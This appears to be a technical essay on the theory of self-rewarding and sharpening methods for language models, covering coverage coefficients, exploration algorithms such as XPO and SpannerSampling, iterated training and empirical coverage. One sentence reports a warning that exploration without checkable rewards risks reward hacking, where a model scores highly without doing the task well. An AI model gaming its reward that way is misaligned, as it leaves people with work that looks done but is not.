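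The error formula implies that a pair has zero loss exactly when θ − θ_β is perpendicular to the feature difference φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). If d of the sampled pairs have linearly independent feature differences, only θ = θ_β gives zero loss on all of them. The scores have no noise, so these d pairs are enough to determine the target, even if none of them contains the mode.

Ordinary sampling from the base model often produces these pairs. The earlier example of independent yes-or-no choices, where the base model makes the more probable choice 60% of the time, is a linear softmax model with one feature per choice. With 100 choices, its C_cov is 1/0.6^100, or about 10^22, but two sampled responses differ on any given choice with probability 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.48.

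If the pairs so far leave some direction undetermined, at least one choice contributes to that direction. With the other 99 choices in both responses held fixed, the two responses agree on this choice with probability 0.52, or differ on it in one of two ways, each with probability 0.24. At most one of these three outcomes leaves the direction untested, so a new pair tests it with probability at least 0.48. Passive DPO therefore needs at most 100/0.48, or about 208, pairs on average.

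So exploration isn't necessary in this case. The drop from 10^22 draws to about 200 pairs comes from using the scores and from a model class that fits the problem. Huang and colleagues' example behaves the same way if its vectors are spread evenly over all directions, since any d random pairs will then almost certainly be independent. The formal XPO theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for the yes-or-no example. With constants set to one and ε = δ = 1/2, it requires more than 10^16 rounds.

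The theorem for passive DPO also does not predict this success. Its bound grows with C_conc, which is enormous here because the class contains models that concentrate on responses the base model almost never gives. The weak step is the general inequality that converts an average squared error e on sampled pairs into an error on other responses. It allows an error of up to √(C_cov · e) at the mode, or about 10^11 · √e, but in the linear model no pair of responses can have an error above about 14 · √e. This is because the base model's pairs vary in every direction, which is the coverage that matters for a linear model, even though the base model rarely produces any particular response.

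### When the base model misses a direction

Passive DPO fails if the two responses in the base model's pairs almost never differ in some direction that matters. Suppose a prompt has a million equally probable ordinary responses and one special response that is twice as probable as each of them. The only feature is 1 for the special response and 0 for the rest, so d = 1 and θ\* = log 2. The special response is the mode, with a probability of about two in a million.

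Two ordinary responses have the same feature, so a pair of them has zero loss for every θ. A pair is informative only if it includes the special response, which happens in about four pairs per million, so passive DPO needs about 750,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing an informative one.

With exploration, the first pair is also uninformative. But the probability of an ordinary response falls as θ rises, so the bonus selects the largest θ in the class. If that is 30, the model gives the special response almost every time. In the second round, the learner scores the special response against an ordinary one, finds a difference of log 2, and can solve for θ_β, so it needs two rounds instead of 750,000 pairs. At β = 0.03, θ_β is about 23.8, which gives the special response a probability above 99.99%.

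For log-probability self-rewards, exploration is indispensable only when the mode depends on a feature that ordinary samples almost never show. Suppose the special response were instead much rarer than the ordinary ones. Passive DPO would still leave θ undetermined and might return a model that favours the special response, as in the million-to-one example. A small KL penalty measured on the current model's own responses would prevent that without exploration.

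The learner in this example can produce the special response on demand because the class contains a model that concentrates on it, and because adjusting a single parameter leads to that model. If each of the million responses had its own feature, the bonus would not favor the special one, and the learner would have to try the responses one by one, which takes on the order of a million rounds.

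## What does exploration still cost?

In the last example, two rounds of exploration replaced 750,000 sampled pairs. The sample bound counts only the pairs in those rounds, not the work of finding the model that produced the special response. For a self-ranking learner, that search could take more work than the sampling it avoids.

### Wider access and repeated refits

The lower bound on sample complexity applies to learners that get probabilities only for responses they drew from the base model. XPO also draws responses from its current model and looks up their probability under the base model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this gives the learner slightly more access. They expect the worst case to still depend on C_cov, but they don't prove it.

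Their hard class of base models suggests they are right. Looking up one response to a rare prompt rules out only that response, so checking the list takes about as many lookups as sampling takes draws. If the learner can also choose which prompts to ask about, it can skip the easy prompt, which removes one factor of 1/ε but leaves the factor C. The extra access is easy to get in practice, since anyone with the model's weights has it.

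Refitting takes more compute, because XPO refits the model after every new pair. If each refit goes through the data once, 10,000 rounds take about 50 million pair evaluations, compared with 10,000 for a single pass of passive DPO. A developer would add pairs in large batches and start each refit from the previous model, but the theorem assumes that every refit finds the exact minimum.

The exact minimum can be very hard to find even for linear softmax models, the only class for which Huang and colleagues work out a small SEC. (In the worst case, SEC is as large as C_conc.) For these models, the squared loss is convex in the parameters θ, so minimising it is ordinary least squares. The bonus, which XPO also minimises, is concave, because the log-probability of a response is a linear function of θ minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If each of the d parameters is bounded above and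 below, a concave function reaches its minimum at a corner of the allowed region. There are 2^d corners, and gradient descent can get stuck at any corner with a lower value than its neighbours.

### Scores and samples as separate budgets

When the reward comes from a human expert or a slow proof checker, it makes sense to use a lot of computation to save a few scores. That reason doesn't apply to self-rewards, because scoring a response by its log-probability takes less computation than writing it. The model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Exploration that saves 750,000 scored pairs still leaves the learner worse off if it needs more computation than generating those pairs would have taken.

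Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two budgets separately. Their rewards are external, and their goal is to get within ε of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. T_data is the number of responses the learner scores, and T_comp is the number it draws. The candidate models are linear softmax models of the form

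π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).

The learner sees the features φ(x, y) only for responses it has drawn. A weak sampling oracle lets it draw from the base model, and a strong one lets it draw from π_θ for any θ it chooses. Assuming a strong oracle is rather generous for long responses, because there may be no quick way to sample from π_θ token by token.

Their measure of coverage, written C_sup here to distinguish it from the average C_cov, is the largest value of π_β(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over all prompts and responses, where π_β is the optimal model. With log-probability self-rewards, C_sup is at most 1/p, where p is the lowest probability, across prompts, that the base model gives its most likely response.

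### Coverage comes back as running time

XPO needs a number of scores of order d²/ε² in this setting, whatever the coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that coverage nevertheless limits the number of draws. With rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that works for all problems with C_sup ≤ C must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or make

T_comp ≥ constant × min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

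draws, even with the strong oracle and a single prompt. At β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, the first two terms are both about 7 × 10^10. If C is one million, the learner therefore needs on the order of a million draws.

In the hard case, the base model almost always gives one common response with reward 0. One hidden response has reward 1, and its feature vector is an unknown unit vector θ\*. The learner has two ways to find it:

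- Draw from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws.
- Draw from π_θ for various θ and hope that one makes the hidden response common. This multiplies its odds by e^(⟨θ, θ\*⟩/β), which is no more than e unless the inner product exceeds β. A random direction in d dimensions does that with probability at most e^(−β²d/2).

The exploration bound is still correct because it concerns T_data, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner can do the necessary computation in a reasonable time.

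### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give a two-phase algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses only the weak oracle. It keeps the number of scores low, and the number of draws it makes is polynomial in C_sup.

In the first phase, the learner draws many pairs from the base model but scores only the new ones. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of a pair's two responses, and let Σ be a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs scored so far. A pair is new if vᵀΣ⁻¹v exceeds a threshold. This quantity is large when v points in a direction that the scored pairs hardly cover. Scoring a pair adds its vvᵀ to Σ, which lowers the quantity for later pairs with similar directions. The number of scored pairs therefore stays below a limit that depends on d and the threshold, however many pairs the learner draws.

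The second phase repeats three steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to all the scored pairs by least squares.
2. Draw one response from the base model and another from a version of the base model tilted towards high predicted reward. In directions the first phase didn't cover, treat the predicted difference as zero.
3. Score both responses and add them to the data.

The learner samples from the tilted distribution by drawing responses from the base model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. Without the cutoff in step 2, the learner could wrongly predict high rewards for responses that the base model almost never gives, and it would then need a very large number of draws to accept one. With the cutoff, the number of draws needed is of order C_sup.

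The guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, is

T_data ≈ (R_max²/β) · d²/min(ε, β) and T_comp ≈ C_sup · (R_max²/β²) · T_data².

Setting d = 100, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and the constants to one gives a million scores and 10^14 · C_sup draws. That many draws might be worthwhile if each score took a week of laboratory work.

SpannerSampling makes little sense with log-probability self-rewards. Sharpening is meant to remove the need for repeated sampling at answer time, but SpannerSampling outputs a sampling procedure that still needs about C_sup draws from the base model for each answer. Best-of-N sampling from the untrained model finds the mode about as fast, since C_sup is close to 1/p when the target concentrates on a mode with probability p under the base model.

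### Why changing the loss isn't enough

Foster and colleagues show that, for a wide family of methods they call proper, a better loss function can't make exploration fast without this extra sampling. A proper algorithm scores only responses drawn from models in the class, as XPO and online DPO do. Assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no proper algorithm can both use a number of scores polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and the inverse of the allowed failure probability, and run in time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and that same inverse. Since C_sup is at most e^(1/β) when R_max = 1, good coverage doesn't remove this limit.

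The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Responses correspond to clauses, and θ\* encodes a truth assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ almost always gives a null response that carries no information. Choosing a useful model to sample from therefore means solving the logic problem. XPO's refit has to do this, so nobody can expect a fast exact version for every linear softmax problem.

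| Method | Scores, as a function of d, β, ε and coverage | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | at least min(C_sup, e^(R_max/β)) | polynomial in each round |
| XPO | d²/ε² | not polynomial in general, under the conjecture |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β · min(ε, β)) | polynomial, including in C_sup |

Working token by token can reduce the dependence on coverage. If the target at most doubles the probability of any token, C_sup can be 2^100 for a 100-token response. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example. The algorithm requires the target's token probabilities to have the same simple linear form, which can fail even when the reward is linear. They describe the result as a proof of concept, with much worse dependence on the other quantities.

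### Do these limits apply to self-rewards?

The two hard cases do not directly apply to a log-probability reward. In both, the base model nearly always gives a worthless response. Under a log-probability reward, that response would have the highest score, so there would be no better response to find.

A variant of the special-response example avoids this problem for the lower bound on draws. Suppose again that one response is twice as probable as each of a million ordinary ones, so it has the highest self-reward. Its feature is now an unknown unit vector in a very large number of dimensions. A learner with the strong oracle still needs hundreds of thousands of draws, because tilting the base model in a random direction hardly ever helps.

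Log-probabilities complicate the matter. Foster and colleagues' learner doesn't see them, whereas a self-ranking learner does, and they leave open what lower bound would hold if it did. Their own hard case becomes easy with exact log-probabilities, by a short calculation that isn't in their paper. If the base model gives the hidden response probability q, then π_θ gives the common response probability

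(1 − q) / (1 − q + q · e^(⟨θ, θ\*⟩/β)).

The learner can get q from the base model's probability for the common response. It can then determine ⟨θ, θ\*⟩ from one draw from π_θ, even though that draw is almost certainly the common response. Repeating this with θ along each of the d axes gives every entry of θ\*, and π_θ\* produces the hidden response almost every time.

The same trick solves the variant with the special response, but it depends on very small differences. With q at one in a million, β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, the learner must typically measure a probability close to one with an error of at most about one part in ten million. The 16-bit arithmetic that language models commonly use is far less precise than that. The theoretical question remains open, but a practical learner probably can't rely on this trick.

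### The price of win/lose labels

All of this assumes the learner receives the scores. If it receives only which response won, the standard bounds again contain a factor exponential in the reward range, R_max. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace this factor to the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve, σ. Converting an error in the estimated win probability into an error in the reward gap requires dividing by the slope of σ at the true gap. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 0.000045, so the error is multiplied by about 22,000.

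For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 10 and 11. The second beats the first 99.995% of the time, and the third beats it 99.998%. Telling these two rates apart takes several hundred thousand comparisons. But if the learner compares the second and third responses directly, the third wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough.

XPO and several related methods always take one response from the base model, so as the trained model improves, its responses win almost every comparison and the labels become uninformative. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, fixes this by training in stages. A fixed model supplies the second response throughout each stage, and the model trained in that stage supplies it in the next. SE-POPO also bases its exploration bonus on the predicted probability of beating the fixed model instead of the predicted reward. The key lemma shows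 that if a response's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The resulting sample complexity is polynomial in R_max, which Chen and colleagues say is a first for online RLHF.

Other recent work drops the bonus and returns to passive exploration, now called greedy sampling. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends this partly because optimism bonuses usually take a lot of computation. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that under Bradley–Terry labels, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only about as fast as (log T)², with no factor for the eluder dimension, which is related to SEC.

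That bound still contains a factor e^(2η). Papers in this line usually write the KL weight β as 1/η, in which case the factor is about 500 million at β = 0.1. Some exponential dependence on 1/β is to be expected. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps every response's probability at least e^(−1/β) times its base probability, so greedy sampling never rules a response out, but it can take extremely long to reach a rare one. Sharpening needs a small β, which increases the bound and can make rare responses even slower to reach.

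The reward-range factor doesn't arise when a self-ranking learner keeps the score differences, but it may still apply when a model judges its own responses in pairs and reports only the winner.

### Exploration bonuses on real models

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a bonus built on the same novelty measure as SpannerSampling. Their feature vector for a response is the model's last-layer hidden state, averaged over the tokens and compressed to 512 numbers. In their first experiments, which involved no training, they drew a large pool of responses to each question, repeatedly picked the response least like those already picked, and counted how many they had to check against the known answer before finding a correct one.

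For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, picking responses with the novelty bonus improved on random picking by more than 50% on two sets of maths problems, a set of programming tasks and the number puzzle Game of 24. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks. Weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct got no benefit or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. The bonus also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent responses look novel without being correct.

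The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because it has to generate the whole pool first. It is therefore most clearly useful where checking is expensive. In a preliminary test on protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 7, though the checks used a structure-prediction model instead of laboratory experiments. Another version adds the bonus to each token's score during generation, which avoids the pool but requires at least one extra pass through the model per token. On 200 hard maths problems, this version solved fewer than ordinary sampling with few responses per problem, and solved more only beyond roughly 500 to 640 responses per problem.

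In the second set of experiments, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the correctness reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved with 256. When allowed many attempts per problem, the model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model, and adding the bonus prevented this.

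These experiments, like those on XPO and SE-POPO, used rewards from outside the model. Tuyls and colleagues leave exploration without checkable rewards to future work and warn that it risks reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. Huang and colleagues tested log-probability self-rewards with best-of-N selection and fine-tuning, but not with XPO.

The GRPO results would be weak evidence for exploratory sharpening in any case. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were less probable under the base model than those from ordinary GRPO. Less probable responses are useful when a checker can confirm that an unusual answer is right, but in sharpening the only reward is log-probability under the base model, so the same change would mean that training had moved away from its target.

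## Does repeating the procedure make up for a weak starting model?

Many practical self-rewarding systems repeat the training round with the trained model in place of the base model, which is simpler than deliberately exploring for rare responses. In the version that theorists study, the current model supplies the pairs, the scores and the reference for the KL penalty. The hope is that a mode the base model almost never produces will become a little more common in each round, until it appears in ordinary samples.

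### What exact repetition does

With unlimited pairs and perfect optimisation, one round raises the current model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them. The next round does the same to the result, so the powers multiply. After T rounds,

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^((1 + 1/β)^T).

For the four-response example at β = 0.5, this gives:

| Rounds | Power | Mode | Second | Third | Single round with the same result |
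|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | β = 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.002 | β = 0.125 |
| 3 | 27 | above 0.999 | under 0.001 | almost 0 | β = 0.038 |

Each round preserves the ranking of responses by probability, so the base model's most likely response remains the most likely in every later model, whether or not it is correct. Repeating exact rounds also can't produce a model that a single exact round with a smaller β couldn't.

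Repeating the procedure does help with near-ties, because it quickly raises the base model's odds to a high power. If the base model's odds between two wordings are 51 to 49, eight rounds at β = 1 increase them to about 28,000 to 1. A single round would need a β of about 0.004 to do the same, and a small β amplifies errors in the implied scores.

### Does a staged approach need less coverage?

The error bound for reward-difference DPO depends on C_π, the average ratio of the trained model's probabilities to those of the model that supplied the pairs. Splitting the training into two rounds can make this ratio smaller in each round than it would be in a single round. In the four-response example, C_π is 1.30 for the round-one target relative to the base model, and 1.37 for the round-two target relative to the round-one target. Going directly from the base model to the round-two target gives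 2.17.

The saving can be far larger for long responses. One example is applying exact rounds at β = 1 to the earlier case of 20 independent yes-or-no choices, where the base model makes the more probable choice 60% of the time.

| | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likelier choice | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| Expected draws to see the mode | 27,000 | 1,600 | 37 | 2.2 | 1.03 |
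| C_π relative to the previous model | – | 2.0 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

The direct step has a C_π of about 26,000.

Repetition helps best-of-N fine-tuning. Suppose the learner keeps the most probable response from each batch of 10, fits a model that treats the 20 choices in a response as independent, and repeats with the new model. A base-model response makes the likelier choice 12 times out of 20 on average. The best of 10 makes it about 15.3 times, which becomes the next model's average. The average rises to 18.0 after the second round and 19.7 after the third, when the most probable response has a probability of about 75%. With enough batches to fit the choices accurately, three rounds of best-of-10 achieve what a single round would need thousands of draws per batch to achieve.

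This works because common responses share most of their choices with the mode, and the learner's model class can use that. (Reward-difference DPO can use it even better. It needs only about 20 pairs here, one for each choice, in a single round.)

The special-response example, in which one response is twice as probable as each of a million ordinary ones, has no such overlap. Exact rounds at β = 1 would again look easy, because the special response overtakes all the others combined after five rounds and C_π never exceeds about 16, compared with about 500,000 for the direct step. But a learner with 10,000 pairs per round has only about a 4% chance of seeing the special response in round one. If it misses, every pair contains two ordinary responses with equal scores, so the loss is already zero. Training that starts from the base model then leaves it unchanged, and round two samples from the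 same distribution as round one. The learner still needs about 750,000 pairs in total for a 95% chance of seeing the special response, however it divides them into rounds.

A small C_π doesn't prevent this because it controls only an average error. In the first few rounds the special response is so rare, even under the target, that missing it completely hardly changes the average.

### When a round gets the order wrong

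With finite data, a round can change the order of the responses, and nothing in later rounds tends to change it back. In the earlier near-tie, the mode's log-probability is 0.04 above the runner-up's, and an exact round at β = 1 would double that lead to 0.08. Suppose an error of 0.2 in the implied scores instead puts the runner-up 0.12 ahead. The next round takes its scores from this model, so the runner-up's lead doubles in each later round, even if all of those rounds are exact. After eight rounds in total, the runner-up is nearly five million times as probable as the original mode.

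A learner can avoid this by scoring every round with the original base model and updating only the reference model in the penalty. Each exact round then raises the power by 1/β, to 1 + T/β after T rounds. Sharpening is slower, but each exact round adds 0.04 to the mode's relative log-probability, while the old error stays at 0.2. The mode catches up in round four and leads from round five. Scoring with the base model therefore lets later rounds correct an early mistake, which they can't do if the scoring model has learned it too.

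### A guarantee for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses the loop in which everything comes from the current model. Its "policy condition number" κ_t is C_cov recomputed for each round. It is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the current model π_t gives its most likely response. So κ₀ is the base model's C_cov, and the paper's lower bound on the failure rate of a single round grows with the square root of κ₀.

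The main theorem concerns T rounds with n fresh pairs in each. If the target model is in Π and β is at most of order 1/√n, then with high probability the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own mode a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of order

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

up to logarithmic factors. Here c is the smallest probability that any model in the sequence gives its own mode on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a mode and its runner-up. The first term in the brackets is stable. The second contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with T, which is the basis for the paper's claim that iteration overcomes poor initialisation.

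The proof tracks κ_t from round to round:

1. The analysis of a single round bounds how often the new model gives the old mode too little probability. The bound grows with √κ_{t−1} and shrinks as 1/√n.
2. An average waiting time can be computed by adding up, over all thresholds u, the share of prompts that wait at least u draws. Inserting the bound from step 1 for these shares gives κ_t ≤ M + K√κ_{t−1}, where M = 1 + 1/c, and K is smaller when n is larger.
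3. The right-hand side has a fixed point U, the value at which U = M + K√U. If κ starts above U, the bound moves towards U, and the remaining distance shrinks each round by a factor of about 1/(1 + √(nc)).

The square root in step 2 keeps the bound from growing without limit. In the paper's interpretation, the early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and after that its accuracy depends only on the amount of data per round. The paper cites experiments in which the model improves most in the early rounds and then levels off. That pattern isn't specific to this mechanism, since improvement also levels off in the four-response example, where the rounds are exact and have no sampling error.

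### The constant c assumes the coverage

The definition of c includes round 0, so the base model gives its mode a probability of at least c on every prompt. The waiting time is then at most 1/c on every prompt, and so is its average, κ₀, which means √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The shrinking term therefore starts no larger than the stable one, so even infinitely many rounds can at most halve the bound.

Models A and B from the discussion of the coverage coefficient illustrate this. Model A gives the mode a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, while model B gives it a probability as low as 1 in 10,000 on a few prompts. Suppose no later round gives any mode a lower probability than the base model does.

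| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| κ₀ | 100 | about 102 |
| 1/c | 100 | 10,000 |
| Brackets after one round | 20 | 110 |
| Brackets after many rounds | 10 | 100 |
| √κ₀, from the one-round analysis | 10 | 10 |

The last row gives the corresponding factor from step 1 of the proof, before c is introduced. For model A, the theorem's bound after many rounds falls to what the one-round analysis already gave. For model B, it is about ten times worse than the one-round bound.

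The paper also states that suppressing the base model's influence takes on the order of log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)) rounds. Since cκ₀ is at most one, its logarithm is never positive, so the formula never gives a positive number of rounds.

The contraction has the same problem. Its fixed point U is larger than M, which is larger than 1/c, so κ₀ always lies below U, and the upper bound rises towards U instead of falling. For example, with c = 0.01, K = 1 and κ₀ = 100, the successive bounds are 100, 111 and 111.5, approaching a fixed point of about 111.6.

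Leaving round 0 out of the definition of c would let the theorem cover an arbitrarily poor base model, but only by assuming that every prompt has a reasonably probable mode from round one onwards, which is most of what one would want to prove. The contraction would also become unnecessary, because κ_{T−1} ≤ 1/c would follow from the definition, and substituting this into the one-round bound already gives the stable term.

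### Success on the model's own mode

The theorem measures success by the probability the final model gives to its own mode, which need not be the base model's mode. A model that answers every prompt with the same sentence meets this criterion perfectly, because its mode has probability one on every prompt, and producing such a model requires no samples.

For a single round, the proof bounds how often the new model gives the base model's mode too little probability. The new model's own mode must be at least as probable as that response. In later rounds, the comparison is with the previous model's mode, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is still the base model's mode.

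The same switch affects the paper's lower bound. The proof shows that any learner must often fail to put more than half of the probability on the *base* model's mode, which is essentially the result of Huang and colleagues. But the theorem states the bound for the new model's own mode, and the fixed-sentence model is a counterexample to that version.

The proof also bounds C_π for the trained model by κ₀ times an unspecified factor α, which the paper then drops as typically harmless. In the million-to-one example with three responses, κ₀ is about 1.7 and C_π for the rival model is about 980,000. Making the third response rarer would make α arbitrarily large. C_conc measures this dependence on the whole class Π. The rival counts as a success by the paper's criterion because it gives its own mode a probability of 99%.

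Adding up the failures across rounds recovers a guarantee about the original mode. If a round gives the previous mode more than half of the probability, the mode stays the same, so the final model's mode can differ from the original only on prompts where at least one round failed. But the sum includes the failures of round one, which depend on √κ₀, and further rounds only add to it.

An argument that isn't in either paper suggests that a better proof wouldn't help in the worst case. After round one, the loop never uses the base model. The pairs and scores in round two come from π₁, which the learner computed from the round-one data, so the learner could have simulated all later rounds by itself. New prompts don't help, because a prompt alone carries no information about the base model's responses to it. The whole loop is therefore one learner that draws 2n responses from the base model, and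 the lower bound applies to it however many rounds follow.

This is consistent with the success of repeated best-of-10 in the yes-or-no example, because the round-one responses there already show which choice is likelier at each position, and the later rounds compute what follows from that. In the hard class behind the lower bound, the responses seen so far give almost no information about the favoured response, so later rounds cannot compute it from them.

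The argument assumes that π₁ depends only on the sampled data. A real network starts from the base model's weights, so it retains information about responses it hasn't sampled. Later rounds can still uncover some of that information. This would happen in the special-response example, where training leaves the model unchanged until the special response is sampled. In that example, T rounds help about as much as one round with T times as many pairs.

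XPO's rounds are different because XPO scores every new response under the original base model, so each round can give the learner a base-model probability it didn't have before. Any worst-case advantage of repetition has to come from these new queries.

### The linear softmax version

For linear softmax models with d features and parameters of norm at most B, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* replaces the dependence on log|Π| with the factor (d log(nB/(dρ)))^(3/2), where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. The rest of the bound is the same, so n must grow at least as fast as d³.

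The paper then states a simplified bound for large T that omits both κ₀ and the factor 1/√c, which can be exponentially large. In Huang and colleagues' example, the responses are exponentially many unit vectors and the mode has a probability of at most 7.4/|Y|, so 1/c is exponential in d.

With repetition, the assumption that Π contains the target can also fail. Each exact round multiplies the parameter vector by 1 + 1/β. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, that is a factor of 101 per round, or about a million after three rounds. The target therefore eventually exceeds any fixed limit B, unless the base model's parameters are all zero. If B is raised to keep the target in Π, log B grows in proportion to T, and the bound gets somewhat worse with every extra round.

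A refinement replaces d with an effective dimension, which counts only the directions in which the features vary appreciably. If the variance in the i-th direction falls exponentially with i, the effective dimension is of order log n. Exponential decay reasonably describes many learned representations, in which a few directions carry most of the variance. If the variance instead falls as i^(−p), the resulting bound improves with more data only when p is above 3.

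The refinement also gives little weight to the directions that matter for a rare mode. In the special-response example, the only feature has a variance of about two in a million. At the scale the paper suggests for n = 10,000, the effective dimension is about 0.02, even though the mode depends entirely on that feature.

### Rounds with a verifier

Repeated rounds have a clearer advantage when each one adds outside information. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* studies a loop in which an external verifier checks the model's responses and the model trains only on those that pass. It treats each round as maximum-likelihood training on the accepted responses and derives finite-sample guarantees for the expected reward.

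According to the analysis, there is a feedback loop in which a better model gets more responses accepted and so has more training data for the next round. With 10,000 attempts per round, a model that is right 5% of the time gets 500 training examples, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 2,000. This growth in data must eventually slow, since going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more examples. The improvement predicted by the analysis also levels off.

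It gives conditions under which moving from easy problems to hard ones has better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture. The benefit is greatest when the difficulty rises at a moderate pace. As in the staged steps above, the model first trains where it already produces some correct answers, which can make correct answers to harder problems more common. But here the verifier supplies new information about correctness in every round. Without a verifier, a model that is confidently wrong can't learn from its own log-probabilities that it is wrong.

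### Other theories of repeated rounds

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models how capability changes during training. It treats the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions as a kind of potential energy that drives improvement. The theory predicts that capability approaches a limit exponentially, and the paper reports this pattern for accuracy and uncertainty across several models and datasets.

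Suppose a model solves 40% of problems, could reach at most 70% with its current verifier, and closes a third of the remaining gap each round. Its solving rate rises to 50%, 57% and 61% over the first three rounds. More rounds bring it closer to 70% but never past it. According to the paper, a limited amount of external data can raise this limit by improving the verifier.

This analysis describes how fast a model uses up an advantage it already has. It doesn't cover how many samples the model needs to find a rare response. Its limit also differs from the one in exact sharpening, where the final model always gives the base model's most likely response, so its accuracy is the share of prompts on which that response is correct.

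*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether gradient-based training finds the optimum, which the other guarantees assume. It adds a reverse-KL penalty to SAIL, an existing online alignment method, and proves that the new objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition within a bounded parameter space. Under this condition, the gradient is small only where the objective is close to its best value, so training can't stall at a poor solution. The paper obtains global convergence with near-linear sample complexity. As with exact sharpening, though, reaching the optimum helps only as far as the objective rewards the right responses.

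A fixed model can also criticise and rewrite its own text in a loop, without any training. *Mirror Loop*, a study described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), ran models from three providers through ten such rounds on four families of tasks. Informational change per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in round three restored it. The survey takes this as evidence that such loops reformulate instead of making progress. The fall is weak evidence for that, because a loop that had settled on a correct answer would also stop changing. The effect of the verification step is more informative, since it suggests that the models could still revise their answers when given something new to respond to.

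## Do real language models have the coverage the bounds assume?

Long responses can make C_cov extremely large. If each token of the mode has probability 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a 512-token mode has probability 0.9^512, or about 4 × 10^(−24). Any guarantee proportional to C_cov is useless if many prompts are like this. For C_cov to be 100 at this length, the mode's tokens need a typical probability of about 99.1%.

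Token probabilities in real responses are less uniform than this. Most tokens in a maths solution are nearly determined by the ones before them, and only a few are uncertain. If 500 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other 12 have 0.6, the expected wait is only about 760 draws. With 50 uncertain tokens instead of 12, it is about 200 billion. So coverage depends much more on the number of uncertain tokens in a response than on its length.

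### What repeated sampling found

Based on repeated sampling, Huang and colleagues suggest that C_cov "may be small" in standard language tasks. They tested seven models available in 2024: four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5. For each of up to 256 questions per task, they drew 50 responses of at most 512 tokens at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

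Picking the most probable of N responses usually stopped improving accuracy once N reached about 10 or 20. The log-probability of the chosen response levelled off at about the same point. Across the seven models, the 50 samples nearly always included a correct answer.

| Task | Kind of answer | Questions with a correct answer among 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | number | 82% to 98% |
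| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | number | 94% to 98% |
| ProntoQA (logic) | true or false | 83% to 100% |
| MMLU (college biology, physics and chemistry) | multiple choice | 95% to 99.9% |

The levelling-off is weak evidence that sampling had found the mode. In the earlier example of 100 independent yes-or-no choices, the base model picks the more likely option 60% of the time. A single response has 60 of the more likely options on average, the best of 10 has about 67, and the best of 50 has about 71. A plot of these averages would flatten in much the same way, even though the mode has all 100 and takes about 10^22 draws to find.

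The probabilities of the sampled responses limit the mode's probability only to a wide range. The mode is at least as probable as the best response in the sample. If its probability were 6% or more, 50 draws would include it at least 95% of the time. So if the best of 50 responses has a log-probability of −50, the expected number of draws needed to sample the mode is at most about 5 × 10^21 and probably at least 17. A log-probability of −50 would not be unusual for a long solution. Huang and colleagues plot the log-probabilities of Phi3.5-Mini's solutions to competition problems on a scale that runs from −400 to 0.

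### Why pass@N does not measure C_cov

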